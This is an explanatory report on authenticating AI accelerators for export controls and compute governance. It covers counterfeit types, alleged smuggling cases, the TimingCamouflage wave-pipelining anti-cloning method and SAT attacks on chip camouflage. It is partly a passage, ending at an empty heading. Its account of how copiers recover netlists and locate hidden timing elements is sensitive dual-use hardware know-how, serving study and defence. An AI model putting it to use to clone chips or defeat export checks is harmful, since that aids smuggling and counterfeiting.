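# Authenticating AI accelerators in hardware for export controls and compute governance

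## What it means for an AI accelerator to be authentic

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. It handles thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor handles only a few. The best-known examples are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, such as the H100 and H200. Accelerators sit on circuit boards inside servers, and operators link many servers together to train one large model.

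Authenticating a chip means checking that it is what someone claims it is. Makers of aircraft, cars and weapons have long needed such checks because a fake part can fail at a critical moment. Checks on AI accelerators also serve legal and diplomatic purposes.

Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since 2022, but restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Compute governance is the broader idea of steering AI development through the hardware it needs. A regulator, or the parties to a treaty, would keep track of accelerators and perhaps limit what their owners do with them. Both depend on records about physical objects. A licence covers a certain number of chips of a certain model for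 a certain buyer, and a treaty declaration might list the chips at a site. These documents are of little use unless someone can check, in person or over a network, that the chip in a server is the one on the list. At the end of 2024 there was no dependable way to do this. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from a Washington think tank, found that exporters and officials could not reliably tell who held AI chips after export.

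The prover is the party that makes a claim about a chip, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The prover may be a reseller, a data-centre operator or a government. The verifier may be a buyer, a customs officer or a remote server. Since the prover may gain from cheating, a useful test has to work even when the prover is trying to defeat it.

### From design to data centre

A digital chip consists of logic gates, flip-flops and the wires between them. A logic gate is a handful of transistors that turns input signals, each 0 or 1, into an output signal by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. A flip-flop stores a single 0 or 1. The clock is a signal that ticks at regular intervals, more than a billion times a second in a modern accelerator. At each tick, every flip-flop stores the value at its input and holds it until the next tick. Between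 ticks, signals travel from flip-flops through gates to other flip-flops, and in conventional design they must arrive before the next tick. As long as a signal meets that deadline, its exact travel time doesn't affect the result.

Engineers describe what the chip should do in a language similar to a programming language. Software turns the description into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and storage elements and the connections between them. The netlist doesn't include their delays. Further software assigns each gate a place on the silicon and routes the wires, producing the layout, a file of geometric shapes for every layer of the chip. Manufacturers use the layout to make a set of masks, the stencils through which a factory projects light to print the layers onto a silicon wafer.

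Few companies do all of this alone. Most buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms and outsource stages of the work, often abroad. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) examines what a dishonest participant could do at each step from design to disposal. During design, such a person can steal the circuit to copy it, or alter the code to add a hidden function.

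The foundry, the factory that makes the chip, has more power than anyone else in the chain. Nvidia owns no foundry and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry needs the complete design to print a chip, and Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues note in *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques* that a malicious one could reconstruct the netlist from the layout file or make more chips than the customer ordered. Extra chips are hard to detect from outside because some chips on any wafer fail, and the design company relies on the foundry to report how many. Guin and colleagues explain that a foundry that understates its yield of working chips can sell the surplus. It can also supply wafers that failed their tests. If it alters a mask to add a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, every chip printed with that mask will contain the circuit.

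A packaging company then saws the wafer into individual chips, mounts each in a package with electrical contacts, tests it and prints the markings. It can also understate yields, sell rejects or print false markings. A board maker mounts the packaged accelerator on a board with voltage regulators and other parts, and adds its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. A server maker then installs the boards in servers. Either maker can fit a wrong or altered part, knowingly or not.

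A typical chip travels about 25,000 miles across several continents, according to Arizona State University, which cites the Semiconductor Industry Association. It then passes to distributors, and Guin and colleagues think every type of counterfeit can enter the supply chain at this stage, mainly through unauthorised sellers. Buying from authorised distributors reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) cites findings by the US Department of Commerce and the standards body SAE International that authorised distributors also encounter counterfeits.

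The owner of the finished chip is the last person who can interfere. *TimingCamouflage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) describes how a copier strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer, identifies the gates, flip-flops and connections in the images, and runs the recovered netlist through an ordinary design process to get a new layout. Every signal in a conventional chip only has to arrive within one clock tick, so the copier can build a working copy from the netlist without knowing the original delays. In principle this applies to a circuit of any size, but an H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and anyone who recovered its netlist would still need a factory advanced enough to make a chip of similar speed.

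### Kinds of counterfeit

In this literature, "counterfeit" covers much more than copies. Guin and colleagues also count used parts sold as new, rejects sold as good, and parts with false markings or paperwork. They sort counterfeits into seven types, five of which matter most for accelerators.

A *remarked* chip carries a false label. The counterfeiter removes the printed marking with chemicals or an abrasive, coats the surface to hide the scratches and prints the marking of a more valuable part. A *recycled* chip is taken off a used board and sold as new, despite any wear from use and sometimes heat damage from its removal. An *overproduced* chip is one that the legitimate foundry or packaging company made or sold outside its contract, often without the usual tests. A *cloned* chip is made by an unauthorised party from a stolen or reverse-engineered design. A *tampered* chip has been deliberately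 changed, for example to make it fail at a chosen moment or leak secrets. In the 2014 survey, Guin and colleagues include changes to the package and firmware in this type, as well as changes to the silicon. The remaining two types are defective parts sold as good ones and parts with forged documents.

The boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. Tehranipoor, a co-author of both surveys, later gave Semiconductor Engineering a list of five categories that leaves out tampering. The omission makes some sense, because a tampered chip can still come from the company named on its package.

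### Five claims in one word

Someone who calls an accelerator authentic may be making any of these claims:

1. The chip is genuine: the company under whose name it is on sale made it or had it made.
2. The chip is unaltered: it matches the approved design, and nobody has added, removed or changed anything in manufacture or afterwards.
3. The chip has a particular individual identity: it is one registered unit, and not merely one of its model.
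4. The chip is where its owner says it is.
5. The owner uses it as declared.

Authentication tests whether a chip is genuine, whether it has been altered and which chip it is. It does not cover the chip's location or use, which can change while the chip stays the same. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. If the chips were genuine, they could have passed any authenticity test on the day of the inspection.

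Location checks depend on identity. In one proposal that CNAS describes, a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. The result is useful only if the registered chip sent the response, not another device with a copy of its credentials.

Whether an accelerator is genuine, whether it has been altered and which unit it is are also separate questions, as the four ordinary cases in the table show. The table assumes that the maker keeps a register of every unit it has accepted for sale.

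| Case | Genuine? | Unaltered? | A registered unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used chip sold as new | Yes | Yes, apart from wear | Yes |
| Cheaper model relabelled | Right maker, wrong model | Silicon yes, markings no | Yes, as the cheaper model |
| Extra run by the real foundry | No | Yes, if the foundry kept to the design | No |
| Real chip with changed firmware | Yes | Silicon yes, firmware no | Yes |

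The used chip sold as new passes every check because the seller lied only about its history. Use may leave physical traces, since transistors slow down as they age. Guin and colleagues mention methods that look for the resulting shift in signal delays, but these need many known-good samples for comparison. A register that held the date of first sale would settle some cases more easily. How much this matters depends on who is verifying the chip. A buyer who paid the price of a new chip has lost money, but an export official has little reason to care, since a used H100 can still train models.

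Nvidia did make the relabelled chip, so checking the manufacturer isn't enough. A verifier has to compare the chip with the design of a specific model. A fraudster who sells to gamers makes a cheap chip look expensive, but a smuggler would rather make a controlled chip look ordinary. Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips that had been declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The article describes false paperwork but doesn't mention any changes to the chips themselves.

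The extra production run is the hardest of the four cases to detect, because the same factory has used the same masks and materials and there may be no physical difference to find. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) proposes identifying a memory chip's manufacturer and part number from its electrical characteristics. The method should catch remarked parts, and also clones, since another factory's process leaves different traces. According to the paper, it might miss overproduced chips, which usually have the same designer and manufacturer as the authorised ones. The same limitation seems to apply to any test that measures only a chip's design or manufacturing process. The extra chip is not genuine because the company never ordered it, which is a fact about a contract. Checking the chip's individual identity can help. Guin and colleagues suggest looking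 up its fingerprint in a database of registered units and treating a missing entry as a sign of overproduction. This works only if the register is complete and the foundry cannot add entries to it.

Changing an accelerator's firmware can make the chip behave quite differently while leaving its circuits exactly as the foundry made them, so the change would not be visible under a microscope. A claim that an accelerator is unaltered therefore has to state whether it covers the firmware. If it does, the verifier needs a trustworthy way to learn what firmware the chip is running.

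### How common are counterfeit accelerators?

The usual statistics on counterfeit chips are old and cover chips in general. Guin and colleagues reported in 2014 that counterfeits made up around 1% of semiconductor sales, that recycled and remarked parts accounted for more than 80% of incidents, and that reports had quadrupled since 2009. Some of that rise may reflect closer attention. These figures can't be used to estimate how many data-centre accelerators are counterfeit, since an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and usually reaches its user inside a server.

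Many fakes have been reported among consumer graphics cards, the cheaper relatives of Nvidia's accelerators. *Beware of the 'surprisingly cheap' RTX 4090 graphics card*, from the price-comparison site DLCompare, describes a card on which someone had sanded the markings off an older chip, the GA102, and laser-etched codes resembling those of the newer AD102. The card did not start, and its misaligned components showed that it was fake. Mujtaba, in *Scammers Now Selling Fake NVIDIA RTX Graphics Cards With Glued-Down Plastic GPUs*, reports cards whose main chip was a piece of plastic. A Tom's Hardware article about a chip-relabelling ring in Shenzhen also mentions that Chinese authorities seized over 40,000 fake Nvidia GPUs relabelled as newer models. The article describes the Shenzhen ring as more dangerous than GPU scams because it allegedly sold to other companies, while GPU scams tend to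 catch uninformed consumers.

There is little public evidence of counterfeit data-centre accelerators. The published summary of EE Times' 2026 article *Hardware Root of Trust Essential for AI Chip Integrity* states that hardware shortages are stimulating a counterfeit market in AI chips, and that experts believe a hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip on which the other security checks rely, could ease the problem. The link with shortages is plausible, since Tehranipoor told Semiconductor Engineering that counterfeits increased during an earlier shortage, but the summary gives no count of counterfeit AI chips and describes no specific case. Many of the other warnings come from companies with a commercial interest. Eclypsium, a security vendor, warns about the AI supply chain, but its example from January 2026 is again one of rebranded consumer graphics cards.

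In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone with two H100 cards asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished because their warranty stickers seemed wrong for factory-sealed goods. A reply recommended attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement about its identity and firmware. Attestation can help identify counterfeits, but a refurbished H100 should pass as easily as a new one. The thread shows that a buyer was worried, but it doesn't establish whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished.

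Large buyers take checking incoming chips seriously. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), from a January 2026 session that the US standards agency NIST lists on its website, included a presentation by Google and Microsoft engineers on "Trustworthy Ingestion of Secure Silicon". Such precautions make sense even if fakes are rare, so they are weak evidence of how common fakes are.

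Some fake AI servers were allegedly made to fool inspectors. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro on smuggling charges (Fortune, 2026). They allege that workers took the labels off servers with restricted Nvidia chips, which went to China, and put them on non-working replicas, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* adds that the defendants allegedly staged these replicas in Supermicro's boxes to get past physical inspections. A fake has to compute to fool a buyer for long, because the buyer will switch the server on, but it only has to look right to fool an inspector who reads labels. Even a crude test that required each chip to run and respond would have exposed the alleged replicas.

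## Hiding part of a design in its timing

A clone that computes correctly would pass any test that only requires a chip to run and respond. A designer can try to prevent such clones by making the netlist alone insufficient to build one. Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to do this, TimingCamouflage, in 2018 and an improved version, TimingCamouflage+, in 2020. In both, the designer removes some flip-flops and adjusts the delays around them so that the chip still works. A copier can see the remaining gates and wires, but also needs to know which signals should arrive late.

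### Why a netlist is usually enough

Suppose a circuit has three flip-flops, F1, F2 and F3, with one group of gates between F1 and F2 and another between F2 and F3. At one clock tick, F1 releases a value into the first group. The value reaches the input of F2, usually with time to spare, and waits there. At the next tick, F2 stores the value and releases it into the second group, while F1 releases a new value into the first. At the third tick, F3 stores the result. Each value therefore spends exactly one clock period in each group, even if the gates need only half that time.

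A flip-flop's input must also stay steady for the setup time, t_su, before the tick and the hold time, t_h, after it. If the clock period is T, the delay on an ordinary path must be at least t_h and at most T − t_su. Any delay between these limits gives the same result.

Because of this tolerance, someone copying the design can work from the netlist without the original delays. Zhang and colleagues point out that the copy can even use a different manufacturing technology.

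### Two values on one path

If the designer removes F2 and connects the two groups of gates directly, a value that F1 releases at time 0 passes through both groups without stopping and reaches F3 between the ticks at T and 2T. F3 stores it at 2T, as before. At time T, before the first value reaches F3, F1 releases a second value, which follows the first through the same gates and wires. Engineers call these values data waves and the technique wave-pipelining.

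F3 still stores the right values at the right ticks if the path delay, d, meets two conditions. The first wave has to be steady at F3 by 2T − t_su. The second wave sets out at T and arrives at T + d, and it must not disturb the first wave before F3 has finished storing it, at 2T + t_h. Together these conditions give:

T + t_h ≤ d ≤ 2T − t_su

If every path created by removing F2 stays within these limits, the circuit behaves exactly as it did before, because the delay of the gates and wires takes the flip-flop's place.

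A copier who doesn't know this will see a path from F1 to F3 and assume that signals should cross it in one clock period. Ordinary design software will then make the path fast enough for that. In the copy, F3 stores each result one clock period too early, and later gates combine it with values from the wrong step of the calculation.

Conventional chips also contain paths that take two clock periods, because designers sometimes allow a slow calculation extra time. Zhang and colleagues explain that these multiple-cycle paths would not stop a copier. Only one wave travels along such a path at a time, so the circuit still works if the copier makes the path fast enough to finish in one period.

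Wave-pipelining is much older than its use against copying. *Wave-Pipelining* (Burleson, Ciesielski and colleagues, 1998) traces it to a 1969 paper by Cotten, who observed that how fast a circuit can accept new values depends on the difference between its longest and shortest path delays, not just the longest delay. If the delays are nearly equal, several waves can follow one another closely without colliding. By 1998 companies had used the technique in memory chips, including the cache of a Hewlett-Packard workstation, and a university group had built an adder that handled nine waves at once. *Not your father's timing anymore* (Schlichtmann, 2019) presents higher speed and netlist security as two applications of the same idea.

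Keeping the delays nearly equal is hard. Burleson and colleagues note that a simple two-input gate can take twice as long to switch depending on whether one or both of its inputs change. Delays also shift with temperature, supply voltage, activity on neighbouring wires and small manufacturing differences. The designer of an ordinary chip can set its clock speed by planning for the slowest case. With wave-pipelining, the fastest case matters too, because the second wave may catch up with the first.

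The clock cannot run too slowly either. The lower limit on d means T cannot exceed d − t_h, whereas an ordinary circuit keeps working if its clock slows. This could be awkward in an AI accelerator, since GPUs change their clock speed to manage power and heat. A designer would probably have to confine the wave-pipelined paths to blocks with a steady clock, or show that the delays change along with the clock.

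### The gray region

A copier who knows about the technique can look for the missing flip-flops. Every wave-pipelined path takes longer than one clock period, so the obvious approach is to estimate path delays from the chip images and pick out the slow ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such estimates would be rough. The delay of a wire depends on its three-dimensional surroundings, on details of the manufacturing process that the copier doesn't know, and on interference from neighbouring wires that switch at the same moment. They represent the copier's error by a number τ between 0 and 1. A path with a true delay of d, here including the setup time, may appear to have any delay from (1 − τ)d to (1 + τ)d. If that whole range lies below T, the path is an ordinary one. If it all lies above T, the path is wave-pipelined. The copier cannot classify the path if the range includes T:

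(1 − τ)d ≤ T ≤ (1 + τ)d

Zhang and colleagues call the range of possible estimates the gray region of the path. The designer makes each wave-pipelined path only slightly slower than T, so that its gray region includes T. A well-optimised chip also has many ordinary paths only slightly faster than T, and these look equally suspicious.

### How much room the designer has

An illustrative calculation shows how tight these requirements are. It is not from either paper, but uses two values from their experiments. If T is 1 nanosecond (ns), t_h is 0.01 ns and t_su is 0.02 ns, the basic limits allow any delay from 1.01 to 1.98 ns.

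The designer then needs a margin, because delays vary from chip to chip and with temperature and voltage. Zhang and colleagues assume that the shortest paths may be faster than planned by a fraction δ, and the longest paths slower by the same fraction, with δ set to 0.15 in their experiments. A path with a planned delay of d has to work even if its real delay is 0.85d, so 0.85d must be at least 1.01 ns, and d at least 1.19 ns. It also has to work at 1.15d, which limits d to 1.72 ns.

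The gray region reduces the upper limit much further. With τ at 0.2, as in the experiments, the copier's lowest estimate is 0.8 × (d + 0.02), which must not exceed 1 ns, so d can be at most 1.23 ns. This leaves a window from 1.19 to 1.23 ns, about 0.04 ns wide, compared with 0.97 ns under the basic limits.

In general, a window exists only if

(T + t_h) / (1 − δ) ≤ T / (1 − τ) − t_su

If setup and hold times are negligible, this reduces to δ ≤ τ, so the designer has to control delays at least as precisely as the copier can estimate them. If they are not negligible, the designer needs slightly more precision. The table gives the result for other values, with the same clock period, setup time and hold time.

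| Designer's margin, δ | Copier's error, τ | Usable delay (ns) | Width (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.19 to 1.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.19 to 1.23 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | none | none |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.12 to 1.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.06 to 1.09 | 0.03 |

With a margin of 0.15, the window closes as soon as the copier can estimate delays to within about 17%. Zhang and colleagues assumed the value of 0.2 for τ rather than measuring what a well-equipped laboratory can do. The copier also has an advantage, because the designer's margin has to cover every chip sold and all the conditions in which it may run, while the copier can take time to study a few chips in a laboratory.

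With a window of 0.04 ns, the slowest path through a removed flip-flop can also be only about 3.5% slower than the fastest. Burleson and colleagues describe a multiplier that its designers balanced by hand for wave-pipelining, but its path delays still ranged from 1.19 to 1.46 ns in simulation. The multiplier used 1990s technology, and a designer hiding only a few paths can choose the easiest places in the chip. But Burleson and colleagues expected newer manufacturing processes to vary more, which could severely limit the choice of timing schemes.

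### Paths that seem unable to carry a signal

Instead of estimating delays, a copier with the netlist and a few genuine chips can work out which inputs will send a signal change along a suspicious path, apply them, and check whether the change arrives within one clock period. One test per path is enough. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues accept that this testing would eventually separate wave-pipelined paths from the rest if cost didn't matter.

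Zhang and colleagues use wave-pipelined paths that look like false paths. A false path is one that no signal change can travel along, under the usual assumption that signals take at most one clock period, because other signals always block it somewhere. False paths occur naturally in most designs, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which they made up as much as 75% of the paths in real circuits.

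One example is a path in a small test circuit called s298. The path runs through an AND gate, then a flip-flop, then an OR gate, and a signal called v₂ feeds both gates. An AND gate passes a change on one input only while its other input is 1, and an OR gate does so only while its other input is 0. The flip-flop lets v₂ meet both conditions, because the change passes the AND gate in one clock period and the OR gate in the next, and v₂ can switch from 1 to 0 in between.

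Once the designer removes the flip-flop, the netlist shows both gates on a single path. The path looks false to anyone who assumes signals cross it in one clock period, because v₂ would have to be 1 and 0 at once to let a signal through. In the working chip, the signal still takes more than one period to cross, so v₂ has time to switch. Zhang and colleagues call this a wave-pipelining false path.

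The usual test equipment does not trigger such a path. *Attacking the TimingCamouflage+ Algorithm* (Mittu, 2021), a master's thesis that claims to undo the method, explains that testers load values through a scan chain, which links the chip's flip-flops for testing. They apply one input pattern, wait, and read the result, but a wave-pipelining false path needs two patterns in succession. Zhang and colleagues concede that a copier might manage this by controlling the logic further back in the circuit, but say that it would require drastic changes to the test equipment. Such a test could also raise false alarms, because designers don't check the delays of ordinary false paths, and some of these may also take longer than one period.

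The designer also includes some wave-pipelined paths that a tester can trigger, which Zhang and colleagues call wave-pipelining true paths. Without them, the copier could assume that every testable path was ordinary and skip the tests.

A copier could still try to calculate the delay of an untestable path from measurements of testable ones. A path's delay is the sum of the delays of its gates and wires, so enough measurements would give a set of equations to solve for the delay of each gate and wire. Zhang and colleagues reply that this requires many tests, that every gate and wire must appear on enough testable paths, and that noise and temperature make the measurements inexact. These are real obstacles, but a gate on an untestable path often lies on a testable path as well, and the team did not try the attack.

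The copier could also simulate the whole circuit under every possible assumption about which false paths are wave-pipelined. With n suspicious paths there are 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to run. That count probably exaggerates the difficulty, because removing a single flip-flop can create many wave-pipelined paths at once. The copier only has to find the places where flip-flops are missing, and there are far fewer of those than there are suspicious paths.

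### Fitting the paths into a circuit

A flip-flop in a real circuit usually has several paths in and several out, rather than one of each as in the example with F1, F2 and F3. If three paths lead into it and four lead out, removing it creates twelve combined paths, all of which must meet the timing limits. Some will be much too short. The designer can slow them with longer wires or with buffers, which are gates that pass a signal on unchanged after a small delay, but this takes up space.

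Zhang and colleagues wrote software that starts with the flip-flops that have the longest incoming and outgoing paths, since these need the least extra delay. It skips any flip-flop with too many connections. It samples up to 500 paths on each side of a candidate and checks whether joining them would produce a wave-pipelining false path.

The main addition in TimingCamouflage+ is retiming, an established technique that moves flip-flops without changing what the circuit computes. Suppose a flip-flop sits just after an OR gate. The designer can replace it with one flip-flop on each input of the gate, and every value still takes the same number of clock periods to arrive. The designer then removes the flip-flop on one input to create the wave-pipelined path, and keeps the other so that the paths through it remain ordinary. This leaves fewer short paths to slow down, and fewer wave-pipelined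 paths close together.

If retiming isn't enough, the software duplicates some of the surrounding gates. The original gates keep their flip-flops and carry the ordinary paths, while the duplicate has no flip-flop in the middle and carries only wave-pipelined paths. To save space, the software connects the duplicate to the original gates wherever it can and deletes any gate that no longer drives anything.

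An optimisation program chooses which flip-flops to move or remove and how much delay to add, while keeping the extra circuitry small. Because it uses simplified gate delays, the software checks the result against more detailed tables and resizes gates or changes buffers where necessary. If a path's delay still falls outside its timing window, the software tries another flip-flop. Zhang and colleagues say this process is not guaranteed to converge.

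The changes might be detectable, because removing a flip-flop leaves an unusually long chain of gates, perhaps with long wires. Zhang and colleagues respond that ordinary paths with time to spare often have long wires too. The designer can also use slower versions of the same gates. These differ only in the impurities the factory implants in the silicon, so their layouts look the same as those of the faster versions. Finally, the software keeps the altered places a minimum distance apart.

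### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested TimingCamouflage+ on ten circuits from ISCAS89, a collection long used to compare design methods. They used a 45-nanometre gate library and aimed for at least 100 wave-pipelining true paths and 100 wave-pipelining false paths in each circuit. The table shows the results for three of the ten. A path is "suspicious" if its gray region includes T.

| | s38417 | s13207 | s4863 |
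|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | 22,179 | 7,951 | 2,342 |
| Flip-flops | 1,636 | 669 | 104 |
| Wave-pipelining true paths | 8,369 | 7,830 | 300 |
| Suspicious ordinary true paths | 637,091 | 294,531 | 359,663 |
| Wave-pipelining false paths | 9,837 | 13,410 | 0 |
| Suspicious ordinary false paths | 594,078 | 728,262 | 70,432,413 |
| Duplicated gates | 105 | 74 | 26 |
| Software runtime (seconds) | 643.8 | 223.4 | 3,564.7 |

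In s13207, the wave-pipelining false paths are hidden among 728,262 ordinary false paths that look equally suspicious, so fewer than 2% of the suspicious false paths are the ones the copier is looking for. Testing all the suspicious true paths in s38417 would take about 645,000 tests. The overhead for the designer is small, since the 105 duplicated gates in s38417 are about 0.5% of its gates and the software took less than eleven minutes.

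The method worked less well on the smaller circuits. The software found no way to create a wave-pipelining false path in s4863, so a copier could find everything in it by testing. In s1423, the software duplicated 91 of only 657 gates, about 14%. Zhang and colleagues expect larger circuits to offer more places to choose from, and the number of duplicated gates did not generally grow with circuit size.

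They also tried two practical circuits, vga_lcd and pci_bridge32. In vga_lcd they created 169 true and 138 false wave-pipelined paths, which required 60 duplicated gates, 25 buffers and 5 extra flip-flops. In pci_bridge32 they created 206 true and 1,162 false paths, which required 43 duplicated gates, 18 buffers and 2 extra flip-flops.

It is less clear how much retiming contributed. In the 2018 experiments, the older method duplicated 321 gates in s38417, although it aimed for only ten paths of each kind. For the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues reran the older method under the same limit on added delay as TimingCamouflage+. It failed on four of the ten circuits, but in s38417 it duplicated slightly fewer gates than TimingCamouflage+. Under that limit, retiming without duplication worked in only one circuit, s15850.

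Zhang and colleagues analysed most of the possible attacks on paper and simulated only the gate-sizing attack. In this attack, the copier treats every suspicious false path as wave-pipelined instead of trying to find the ones that are. The copier then adjusts the gates until each of these paths has a delay of between one and two clock periods. This is risky even if a false path never carries a signal, because the same gates also lie on ordinary paths that have to stay fast. A false path may also begin to carry signals once its delay exceeds one period, as the s298 example shows.

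The attack failed on every circuit, even though the simulations included only a small share of the false paths. Zhang and colleagues got the same result in 2018 and also found that many of the slowed paths could carry signals. These results are fairly good evidence that this shortcut doesn't work, but they reveal little about the other attacks, which the 2020 paper leaves to future experiments.

All of these experiments took place in design software. Zhang and colleagues simplified the delay model by holding constant some of the electrical conditions that affect how fast a gate switches. This simplification is significant because the method's window may be only a few per cent wide. Only tests on manufactured chips could show whether real delays stay inside it.

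The circuits are also tiny compared with AI hardware. At roughly four transistors per gate, s38417 would have about 90,000 transistors, around a millionth as many as an H100. Protecting a large chip might well add little overhead, since the designer only has to alter a few places. But the results do not show that the delays would hold in a much newer manufacturing process, or how much of an accelerator would stop working in a copy that got those places wrong.

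### Camouflaged gates and logic locking

TimingCamouflage belongs to a larger family of methods for hiding a design. Camouflaged gates conceal what individual gates do. In one scheme that Mittu describes, a gate inverts its input if a tiny electrical contact inside it is real, and passes the input on unchanged if the contact is a dummy. The copier cannot easily tell real contacts from dummies in the images. Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the chip computes correctly only with the right key. SAT attacks, which use a logic solver to choose revealing tests for a working chip, can undo many schemes of both kinds. TimingCamouflage leaves the gates recognisable and needs no key, so a designer could combine it with either method.

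The methods also protect against different attackers. A foundry that makes extra copies of a locked chip cannot sell them as working parts without the key. Mittu points out that camouflage doesn't prevent this, because a camouflaged chip works as soon as it leaves the factory. TimingCamouflage has the same weakness. The foundry's layout file includes the gate sizes and wire lengths that produce the hidden delays, so any extra chips the foundry makes will have the right timing.

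## Whether hidden timing can prove a chip genuine

Zhang and colleagues designed TimingCamouflage+ to stop people copying chips. They describe no test that a buyer or an inspector could run. But if only the real manufacturer can produce the right delays, it seems natural to treat those delays as proof of origin. That argument has five premises:

1. Genuine chips behave in a way that the netlist does not record.
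2. A copier cannot reproduce this behaviour.
3. A verifier can observe it in the field.
4. Nobody can fake the observation.
5. Copying is the threat that matters.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists "Designing hard-to-spoof chip IDs" as an unsolved technical problem and mentions two approaches. A factory could engrave a unique identifier on each chip, or the designer could add a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose responses depend on random manufacturing variation. The paper leaves open how secure and practical these approaches would be and how they would affect the chip's performance.

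That discussion does not mention hidden timing, and Reuel and colleagues cite neither of the TimingCamouflage papers. When they discuss timing in connection with a chip's location, they mean the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Hidden timing could not supply the IDs they want, because every chip of a given model would have the same hidden paths.

### What a genuine chip does differently

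At its normal clock speed, a chip with hidden timing gives the same outputs as the original design. Only a careless clone behaves oddly.

A copier therefore doesn't have to reproduce the delays. A copier who works out where the flip-flops used to be can put them back and build a conventional chip. At normal speed, its outputs would match a genuine chip's in every test.

The argument also depends on manufacturers using the method. No maker of AI accelerators appears to have announced that it does. Zhang's team and Mittu, who attacked the method, both worked with simulated circuits rather than manufactured chips. A company could use hidden timing without saying so, but then only that company could check for it, and a customs officer or foreign inspector would have to trust its result.

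### When the clock slows down

A genuine chip and a clone with its flip-flops restored would behave differently at a slower clock, because a two-wave path in the genuine chip fails once the clock period exceeds the path's delay minus the hold time.

In the worked example, with a clock period of 1 ns and a margin of 15%, the usable delays ran from 1.19 to 1.23 ns. If a path in the middle of that range has exactly its planned delay of 1.21 ns, its longest safe clock period is 1.20 ns, and it fails below about 0.83 GHz. But the designer has to allow for chips in which the path is 15% faster, with a delay of about 1.03 ns. The longest safe period is then 1.02 ns, and the path fails below about 0.98 GHz. A company that sold this design as a 1 GHz chip could guarantee correct results only if the clock never slowed by more than about 2%.

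Many chips stop the clock in idle blocks. If the clock stops while two waves are on a path, the second wave reaches the end before the next tick and the first value is lost.

These figures assume that delays stay fixed, but a chip that lowers its clock speed usually also lowers its supply voltage, which slows the gates. If every delay grew in proportion to the clock period, the hidden paths would still work.

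The match would have to be very close, though. Suppose the chip slows from 1 GHz to 0.8 GHz, which lengthens the clock period by 25%, and the lower voltage also slows the gates by 25%. Voltage affects wire delay much less. If wires account for a fifth of the path's delay and that delay stays the same, the whole path slows by only 20%, from 1.21 to 1.45 ns. The path must now take at least 1.26 ns, but in the fastest chips it takes only 1.23 ns, so it fails. Zhang and colleagues often add delay with longer wires, which makes the mismatch worse. Their other option, slower versions of the same gates, should cause less trouble because the delay of those gates depends more strongly on voltage.

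Voltage scaling has two other limits. Below a certain voltage, gates and memory cells stop working reliably, so a chip that has to slow down further can lower only its clock. The second limit comes from the order in which the chip changes clock and voltage. It normally lowers the clock before the voltage when it slows down, and raises the voltage before the clock when it speeds up, so that the gates are never too slow for the clock. The gates are therefore briefly faster than they need to be during each change, which is harmless on a conventional path but can break a two-wave path.

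Putting the hidden paths only in blocks with a steady clock and voltage would avoid these problems, but it would protect less of the chip, and a copier who knew about the restriction would know which blocks to search.

### How a SAT attack works

A copier who has the netlist and a working chip can look for the hidden parts with a SAT (satisfiability) attack. The attack uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist.

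Suppose the images of a chip don't reveal whether a certain gate is AND, OR or XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The copier uses the solver to find inputs for which the candidates give different outputs. The solver might return 1 for both inputs, since an AND or OR gate would then output 1 and an XOR gate would output 0. The copier tries this on the working chip. If the output is 0, the gate is XOR. If it is 1, a second test with inputs 0 and 1 distinguishes AND from OR.

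In a real circuit, each candidate is a combination of guesses about many hidden elements. A hundred elements with two possible states each give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but one well-chosen test can rule out a huge number of them. The attack ends when the solver proves that no input can distinguish the remaining candidates. These all compute the same function, so the copier can use any of them.

Designers can slow the attack by making each wrong guess cause errors on very few inputs. Each test then rules out few candidates, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially. Mittu cites a proof that any camouflage or locking scheme open to a SAT attack can resist it only if wrong guesses cause very few errors. A copier who guesses wrong therefore still has a chip that nearly always works.

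This trade-off also makes authentication harder. If a clone gives wrong answers in many tests, the copier can use those tests to find the mistake. But if it fails almost none, a verifier will miss the difference unless they know exactly which input to try.

### Attacks on TimingCamouflage

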